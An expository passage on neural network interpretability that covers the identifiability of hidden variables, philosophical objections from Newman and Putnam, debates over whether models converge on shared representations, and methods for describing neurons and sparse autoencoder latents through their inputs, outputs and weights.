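Statisticians face a closely related problem when they try to recover hidden variables, such as a text's topic and sentiment, from the data those variables are assumed to produce together. The variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them. They are usually identifiable only up to harmless changes, most often permutation and rescaling.

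The sum of terms *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ in a sparse autoencoder shows why these two changes are so hard to rule out. The sum stays the same if we permute the terms, or if we double *f*ᵢ and halve **d**ᵢ. The numbering and units are therefore arbitrary unless we impose a convention, such as giving every direction a length of 1. Permutation corresponds to the relabelling in the weekday example, and rescaling corresponds to the missing scale in Curto and Itskov's maps.

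Recovering hidden variables from activations alone requires assumptions. Suppose two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so we cannot tell from the data whether the original variables were the two axes or a pair of diagonals. Joshi and colleagues point to proofs that, without additional structure, recovering hidden variables from unlabelled data is impossible in general. Sparsity is one such assumption, but they stress that finding interpretable latents does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found the only correct set.

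Their example of a positive result is a type of autoencoder trained on pairs of samples that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to permutation and rescaling. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Even when it does separate them, the theorem does not determine which recovered variable is sentiment, because the order of the variables is arbitrary, so a person still has to look at the texts to find out.

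### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty about a century ago. Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, identifies this position as an early form of structural realism. On this view, we can learn from physics how things are related, but not what the things or the relations are in themselves.

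In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that knowing only the world's structure would be almost no knowledge. Suppose we list any seven objects from a kitchen drawer in some order, such as fork, corkscrew, candle and so on. If we define a relation that holds between each object and the next, and between the last and the first, the objects have the same structure as the days of the week. The relation is artificial, but it is true that some relation with this structure exists among them. The same construction works for any structure and any collection with enough members. Therefore, if we say only that the world has a certain structure, without saying which relation has it, we say little more than how many things there are.

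Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language, most fully in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose Rex is a dog that barks, and we reinterpret English by swapping him with the city of Paris. "Rex" now refers to Paris, and "barks" now applies to Paris and to everything that barks except Rex. "Rex barks" is still true. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam concluded that even a complete list of true sentences does not determine what their words refer to.

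Putnam's argument allows far more relabellings than the weekday example. In that example, we fixed the order of the days in time in advance, and only 14 of the 5,040 possible labellings respected it. If we may reinterpret "the day after" as well as the names of the days, all 5,040 fit.

Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter, replying that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had assumed some continuity in space and time between our perceptions and their causes. Some later structuralists have tried to keep more of the original position by treating only our descriptions of unobservable things as purely structural and letting words for observable things keep their ordinary meanings. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman objected in 1985 that, beyond its observable consequences, such a theory would still imply little more than how many unobservable things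 there are.

David Lewis's reply is probably the most promising. Some properties and relations mark real divisions in nature and others are gerrymandered. Being a dog, for example, is more natural than being either Paris or a dog other than Rex. Requiring a correct interpretation to favour natural properties where it can would rule out most of Putnam's alternatives. Putnam answered such proposals by saying that any further condition is just more theory, whose words we can also reinterpret. Lewis responded that the condition is about how words relate to the world, whatever words we use to state it. This seems right to me, but natural properties do not solve the whole problem for networks, because days and bus stops are both ordinary things and neither is obviously gerrymandered.

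The successful experiments avoid Newman's objection because the researchers specified the relations on both sides. Curto and Itskov matched co-firing with overlap in physical space. Dar matched cosine similarity in one model with cosine similarity in another, where it was possible to find out what the embeddings stood for. Such claims are substantive and can be false, but they are no longer purely structural.

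A strict structuralist could respond that a component's content is nothing more than its position in the whole structure of relations. Culcu describes a general view of this kind, on which entities exist but their place in a structure defines them. If the structure includes only what is inside the network, the ring of days and the ring of bus stops have the same content, which some defenders of narrow content might accept. The two rings can have different contents if the structure also includes inputs and outputs, but the description then refers to things outside the network.

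### Do networks converge on the same geometry?

Matching without labels works only if different networks arrange their representations in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. To measure this, they gave a vision model a set of images and a language model the captions, then compared the similarities among the image representations with those among the caption representations. The image-caption pairs already establish which states correspond, so the test measures how well the geometries agree.

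Researchers disagree about how much the evidence shows, partly because there are several ways to measure agreement between models. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two models share. For example, if four of the ten images closest to a beach image in the vision model have captions among the ten closest to the beach's caption in the language model, the overlap for that input is 0.4. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the two models' entire similarity matrices.

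*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from chance. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA gives higher scores to models with longer lists of activations, even when their activations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole comparison many times with the captions randomly reassigned to different images, and counted only similarity well above the resulting chance level.

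Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with texts. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models also did not agree on the distances between nearby inputs. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not necessarily on the geometry as a whole.

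Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed too much. The chance level for the best score over all layers itself depends on the models' activations. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from measurements on each model separately. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language model, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question.

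Shi and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of images, and attributed the collapse at least partly to scale. The ten nearest images in a set of a million are much more alike than the ten nearest in a set of a thousand, so the larger set tests agreement about finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, overlap was more stable in several of their tests.

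The local version might be enough for inferring content. We can tell roughly what an unlabelled state is about from its labelled neighbours, even if the distance between the states for beaches and tax forms differs across models. But neighbour lists contain less information than a full matrix, so more labellings may fit them.

### The same geometry with different contents

Two networks with identical similarity matrices can still respond to different properties. Suppose one network responds only to colour and the other only to shape, and we test both on red squares and blue circles. Each network treats the red squares as alike and the blue circles as alike, so the matrices are the same.

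Adding red circles and blue squares lets us tell the networks apart, as long as we know which image produced each state. The colour network now groups red squares with red circles, while the shape network groups them with blue squares. Without the images, the two networks are indistinguishable again, because each matrix has four kinds of item in two pairs, and swapping the red circles with the blue squares turns one matrix into the other.

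This also happens with real networks. Marin Dujmović, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues examined representational similarity analysis, a standard neuroscience method that compares two systems by their similarity matrices. They found that systems that demonstrably work differently can receive high similarity scores when properties of the test images vary together.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the corresponding argument against the Platonic hypothesis. Similarity scores show that two models organize their inputs in similar ways, but a state can vary with many things, such as a dog, the light reflected from it, and the conditions in which a horse looks like a dog. Agreement between models does not determine which of these the state represents. The evidence for convergence is therefore compatible with the weaker conclusion that models trained on large amounts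 of data develop similar useful structures.

Landau and Keren take Gröger and colleagues' correction as a sign that this philosophical worry has practical consequences. The two problems seem separate to me. The correction addresses similarity between two models that arises by chance, but the worry about content would remain even if the similarity were genuine. Two models could match perfectly because both learned the same shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on.

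Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the model and how later parts of the network use it. A simpler first step is to restore the deleted inputs and see what the red circles and blue squares were.

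## Describing a component by the inputs that activate it

A researcher can describe a component by reading the passages or viewing the images that activate it and identifying what they have in common. A person can do this for a few hundred components, but large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents, so language models now write most of the descriptions.

### Writing and scoring a description

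In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a method that scores a description by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real activations. Cunningham and colleagues later used this method for latents. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

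Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the method cheap enough for latents. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of varied text and record every latent's activations.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active, and mark the activating tokens.
3. Have a language model write a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
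4. Give only the description to a language model, and ask it to tell 100 activating passages from 100 on which the latent is inactive.

Step 4 has two main variants. In detection, the model judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked in a passage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names detection and OpenAI's original method, simulation, as the two dominant approaches. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents costs about $200. One of their descriptions, roughly "feminine third-person pronouns and nouns", scored 0.95 for detection, where guessing would give 0.5. A much vaguer one, covering nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68.

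### The function that a description approximates

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the aim of such a description as approximating the function from input to activation in a form humans can interpret. Let *a*ᵢ be the component's activation on the *i*th input, and let *c*ᵢ be the degree to which the description applies to that input, according to a person, a labelled dataset or a model. Almost every published score for a description is a function *s*(*a*, *c*) of these two lists.

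One example is a neuron that is active only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

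| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, recall cannot distinguish the description "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish it from "dog". The density limit *p*/*d* applies to recall, and *d*/*p* applies to precision. A common test is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether they fit the description, which measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring formulas by removing half of the correct labels or adding extra ones. Only five reliably gave the damaged labels a lower score. Ordinary correlation was one of the five, but it failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as OpenAI had done.

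### What the inputs add to a profile

One latent in an autoencoder for layer 18 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the automatically generated description "mentions of coffee and related terms". If we shuffled the latent's activations, this description would become false, but the latent's profile would still be accurate.

The description also predicts how the latent will respond to new texts, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested some of these predictions. The latent was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage, and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese translations. The researchers then wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino. Both the latent's maximum activation and its average when active rose with each level. But the latent did not respond to "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema",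 so the description is slightly too broad even in this clear case.

### Different datasets suggest different descriptions

Which inputs activate a component most strongly depends on the collection they are drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have arrived at a clear description, with no obvious reason to doubt it.

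Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. More worryingly, 82% of the top-activating sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space had a pattern.

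Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often resemble each other, even if the direction represents nothing. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences ranks highest in each. The same reasoning applies to any network that places similar inputs close together. A theme shared by ten top examples is therefore weak evidence about a component unless it also appears in the top examples from other data.

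### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's descriptions on new sentences. They sampled 300 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each one, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping.

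These were supposed to be among the best descriptions in the dataset. The scores were misleading because OpenAI calculated each from about ten passages, half top-activating and half random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

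Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. They gave it prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its activation on a prompt about a different year. If the model used that neuron to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match the other prompt's year. They found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

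Descriptions of latents also tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the description will probably leave out that condition and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Huang and colleagues got worse results for neurons, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

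A description can also be too narrow. A latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B is described as "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Rare exceptions like this are hard to catch. If one in a hundred of the latent's activations were on "coffin", a test with 50 activating passages would more likely than not include no coffins, and a single coffin would lower the score only slightly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports a similar latent whose description mentions Morocco, but it is also active on "mor" in other words. Another has a description about exposure to "hazards or influential experiences", but it is also active on a photographer's exposure settings.

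Such errors are easy to correct once someone thinks of the right test word. "The token 'coff'" is a good description of the coffin latent. It also fits an experiment in which the researchers suppressed the latent while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, and the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

### Weaker activations

The inputs that activate a neuron most can account for little of its total effect on the network, which weakens the case for describing the neuron by those inputs alone. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a large test set. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top 100 for about 1.5%,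 and the top tenth of images for only 31%. The top 15 images each had nearly nine times the effect of an average image, but there were too few of them to make up much of the total.

A neuron's weaker activations can correspond to different concepts from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 responds most to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds mainly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which for this neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The sum predicts the neuron's activation for every image, so it can be tested across the whole range of activations.

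A simpler remedy is to show the describing model examples of all activation strengths. When Paulo and colleagues tried this, the descriptions covered more of the weak activations, but some became too broad to be informative. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were more specific and better at excluding inactive passages. We would expect this trade-off if some latents have no single short description that fits their whole activation range.

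### Several concepts in one component

One description is not enough for a component that responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PRISM, that gives each component five. It takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the component's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. Earlier work had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include one for quantities and time periods and another for indefinite articles.

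To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fitted it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the component more strongly than a randomly chosen text does, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. But picking the best of five after seeing the scores gives PRISM an advantage, and the average over all five was only 0.65. A correct description of just one of a neuron's several concepts should still score well, so many of the five were probably inaccurate. For latents of sparse autoencoders, even the best of five did no better than single descriptions from a competing method. Both scored 0.57 in one model, and PRISM scored 0.54 against 0.58 in another.

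In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test each proposed concept separately by making new pictures of it with an image generator and measuring how often these pictures strongly activate the neuron. The top images for one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18 suggested two concepts, a small round beard and a curly, dense coat. Pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures of small round beards did so only 26% of the time. Presumably many of the animals in the original photographs had both. New pictures can therefore separate properties that occur together in a dataset. Because the test measures precision, however, a description that is too specific could still pass.

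### Latents that miss matching inputs

A latent's activating passages can share an obvious theme even if the latent is inactive on most other passages with that theme. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages, had a language model write ten similar ones, and calculated the latent's sensitivity, which is the fraction of the new passages that activated it. The language model was not given a description of the latent, so a bad description could not have caused a low sensitivity.

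They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If the passages were independent, a latent that responds to 80% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. The same latent would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 trials, so this kind of chance cannot explain the 23.

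The new passages might have differed from the originals in some way that mattered. To check this, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from activating ones, and gave 83% of the activating passages the same rating. These latents may still track a narrower property that people do not notice, in which case the latents would be reliable and the themes people saw in their examples would be too broad.

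Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. One known cause is absorption, in which a latent for mathematics is inactive on passages about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. The description "mathematics" then fits every input that activates the general latent, but it also fits the algebra passages that don't. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents in the largest autoencoders, because they were too rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, so the problem of low sensitivity could be larger than they measured.

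### High scores without good descriptions

A description may score badly because of the autoencoder, the scoring formula or the model that wrote the description. *DECODE* (2026) points out that there are no known correct descriptions of latents to check against. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline.

High scores are hard to interpret too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests for latents of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of latents. The inactive passages in these tests had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the active ones had 1.9. A program that only counts the marks, and is given the number in the inactive passages, reaches 96.9% accuracy, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 83.8%.

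The language models probably didn't rely on this shortcut, since one of them did about as well when Chen removed it. The descriptions also contain real information. In a separate test on passages without such cues, predicted and real activations had a correlation of 0.33 when the scoring model had the right description, and 0.01 when it had a different latent's description. But a program can exceed 84% accuracy without reading anything, which makes that figure much less impressive.

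### Random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the standard method to language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing their weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe and score 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

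The likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a latent that is active on the word "river" and little else. The description "the word 'river'" is correct for that latent and deserves its high score. Heap and colleagues' control fits this explanation. When they gave a trained network new random numbers in place of a word each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

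They also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they tracked something more abstract than single words. The usual scores do not measure this difference. A good score is evidence that a description predicts activations, but it does not show that the network learned the component in training or uses it for anything. In the philosophers' strict sense, the "river" latent in a random network represents nothing, because the network has no appropriate behaviour for it to drive.

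Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they required each latent's writing direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Descriptions of these latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The latents could still learn a good deal under this constraint, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves the writing directions considerable room to change, and the reading directions, which determine when a latent is active, were unconstrained. When the researchers fixed the reading directions at random values, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

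Some tests do distinguish trained autoencoders from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with properties that people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The scores fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and one score fell almost to zero.

### Descriptions that no input can separate

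More varied inputs would expose many of these mistakes. Novels would have undermined the song description of BERT's neuron 221, and one sentence about a funeral is enough to show that the coffin latent is not specific to coffee. But no test of this kind can separate two descriptions that are true of exactly the same inputs. The score *s*(*a*, *c*) depends only on the activations, *a*, and on which inputs fit the description, *c*, so both descriptions get the same score.

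Suppose a neuron is active on every drawing of a triangle with three equal sides, and on nothing else. "Triangles with three equal angles" describes its activations equally well, because every triangle with one property has the other. A larger dataset would therefore not help to choose between the two descriptions. A language model might predict the activations better from one wording than from the other, but that difference would come from the language model rather than the neuron. Similarly, if a latent is active on exactly the passages that mention coffee, its activations fit "coffee" and "expressions for coffee" equally well, because those are also exactly the passages that contain some expression for coffee.

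## Describing a component by its weights and its effects on outputs

Two latents could be active on exactly the same passages about coffee and still affect the model's output differently. One might make other words for coffee more likely, while the other makes the names of cafés more likely. Examining the activating inputs cannot reveal this difference, because they show only what makes a component active. An output-side description captures it by describing how the component's activation changes the model's output.

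### Projection and amplification

At each token, a language model keeps a running state, a list of numbers to which every layer adds something. At the end, the model multiplies this state by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A latent or neuron adds its own direction to the state in proportion to its activation, so we can ask which logits that direction would raise.

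Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, use two methods to answer this. The first, vocabulary projection, treats the component's direction **v** as if it were the whole final state:

**w** = **U** · LayerNorm(**v**)

**U** is the unembedding matrix, LayerNorm centres and rescales the state, and **w** contains one score per token. Suppose the rescaled direction is (1, 2), the row of **U** for "war" is (1, 1) and the row for "tea" is (1, −1). "War" then scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "tea" scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the component promotes "war" and suppresses "tea". A language model describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

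Projection needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with the component's contribution. The second method, token change, includes those effects because it runs the model. The researchers take 32 random passages, fix the component's activation at a high value, and measure the average change in each token's logit. A language model then describes the tokens whose logits changed most. Both methods can describe an effect only in terms of tokens, so they may work poorly for a component that tracks, for example, a word's position in the text.

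### Each method does best on its own test

In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a component is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write more about war. Together, these observations suggest that the component helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither "business competition" nor "war" alone describes it well.

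Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how common such differences are by giving two tests to descriptions of about 12,000 latents and neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The description passed if the fitting sentences activated the component more on average than the others. In the output test, the researchers amplified the component while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other components chosen at random. The description passed if a judge model matched it to the text from the right component, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

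Descriptions based on the most activating inputs did better on the input test for every model and type of component, while the two output-side methods, projection and token change, usually did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the input-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% for projection and 74% for token change. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests. In Gemma 2 2B, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points.

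The input test is lenient. The description "animals" would probably pass for a neuron that responds to pets, since sentences about animals activate it more than sentences about tax. The output test is harder. Even the best descriptions passed it only about 66% of the time for latents trained on the running state, and 45% to 50% of the time for components of a single layer's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each layer changes the state only gradually, so amplifying one of its components may not visibly change the writing.

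Output-side descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried 1,600 prompts on each. Some prompts were written to fit the latent's output-side description, and others combined tokens that the two methods had found. This activated 62% of the latents trained on the running state, but only 9% of those trained on a single layer's output. Most of the latents that activated needed only a single token after the marker that begins a text. They had seemed dead because the original dataset lacked inputs that activate them. However, a single token is unlike ordinary text, and with 1,600 prompts per latent, a few latents might also have activated on tokens chosen at random.

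### Equivalent, Shift and Break

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent three descriptions: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected, which the paper calls the functional interpretation. A language model agent proposes all three, tests them, and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds. The agent measures a latent's effect in passages that already activate it, usually at the token where the activation is highest, whereas token change uses random passages.

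Each description has its own score:

- **Input score:** A language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, and to pass, both rates must be at least 0.8.
- **Output score:** This is the share of the total increase in logits that falls on tokens fitting the description, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that also fit it. A description passes at 0.5.
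- **Functional score:** A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. A description passes at 4.

Suppose amplifying a latent raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but also fits "fierce", whose logit dropped by 1, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

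Liu and colleagues sampled 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers. All three initial descriptions passed for 20 latents, and all three passed for 200 after revision. On 100 of the latents, the final output descriptions scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.28 for token change. The agent had an advantage in this comparison because it could see its score and try again.

For 215 of the 250 latents, the input and output descriptions both passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these into three classes, using a language model's classifications and their own review:

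| Class | Relation between input and output | Share | Activating inputs | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift | Different concepts with a supported connection | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| Break | No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

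Shift and Break together account for 70.7% of the latents with reliable descriptions of both input and output, so most of these latents differed in meaning between the two. The figure depends heavily on how strictly we define "the same concept". Under the classifier's instructions, a broad shared topic is not enough for Equivalent. One latent classified as Shift is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". A more generous judge might have called it equivalent. When two of the researchers independently labelled 40 latents, they agreed on the class for 70% of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared 100 latents from the same model, using projection and looser categories, and found similar input and output descriptions in 41% of cases.

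The procedure may also partly explain why so few latents were classed as Break. The agent kept revising its descriptions until the judge accepted a connection between them, so it had many chances to find one. The analysis also leaves out the 35 latents without two reliable descriptions, and these might have had a different mix of classes.

Even so, we should expect much of Shift from a system trained to predict the next word. The word after "apologize" is more likely to be "for" than another word about apologies. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that is active on "on" and certain verbs, and that mainly produces phrases like "the basis of". An input-side label such as "the word 'on'" would be correct but would leave out the component's effect on the output.

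Descriptions of a neuron's inputs and outputs can even conflict. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of GPT2 models that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years, but are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. The researchers suggest that these neurons correct the estimates of earlier neurons that promote the same tokens. "Years" would be a reasonable description of the inputs to a neuron that suppresses years, but amplifying that neuron would make years less likely.

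### Descriptions from weights alone

Vocabulary projection needs no sample of text, but its result is confusing for a neuron that does several unrelated things, because the tokens for all of them appear in one list. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate them with a method called ROTATE. It relies on the kurtosis of one neuron's scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary, rather than of its activations on many inputs. A neuron that strongly promotes a few related tokens and barely affects the others has high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron among those already known to promote a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons.

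ROTATE takes a neuron's weight vector and looks for a nearby vector whose token scores have higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + *K*) + (1 − cos θ),

where *K* is the kurtosis of the new vector's scores, θ is the angle between the new vector and the original weights, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the search could drift to any direction with high kurtosis, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron. Having found one vector, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, ROTATE hides the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again, up to 50 times.

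Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A channel passed if sentences written to fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than other sentences did. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of the sparse autoencoder latents that best matched the same neurons. The researchers also removed single channels from the weights that determine what a neuron adds to the state, then had the model turn the altered weights into text. A channel's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often when that channel was removed, and slightly more often when a different one was removed.

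On moderately activating inputs, a judge model preferred whole-neuron descriptions put together from channels to the best input-based descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the most activating inputs, the channel-based descriptions were almost tied with descriptions that combined such inputs with projection. This difference is plausible because the strongest activations show only part of what a neuron responds to.

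ROTATE finds channels without data, but the descriptions in these tests used data. To describe a channel, Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model the channel's top 50 tokens and the passages that activated it most in a sample of 2 million tokens. They chose layers where the weights align well with the vocabulary, so the results may be worse in other layers.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, WeightLens, avoids example passages when naming components too. It works on the reading and writing weights of transcoder units, and has three steps:

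1. Compare the unit's reading weights with the embedding matrix, which turns each token of the input into numbers, and keep the tokens with unusually high scores. A similar projection of the writing weights gives the tokens that the unit promotes.
2. Find units in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens already found for them to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model, and keep only those that activate the unit.

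The tokens that remain are the description, so the method needs no language model to write it. After the third step, 59% of units in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B had any tokens left. For those units, the descriptions predicted what would activate the unit about as well as descriptions based on activating passages, or better. They were worse at excluding other inputs, probably because many units also depend on context. For example, a unit may be active on "the" only when the text has already mentioned the thing that follows, and a single token cannot express that condition. For the units with no tokens left, activation-based descriptions also scored poorly.

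### The vocabulary already has labels

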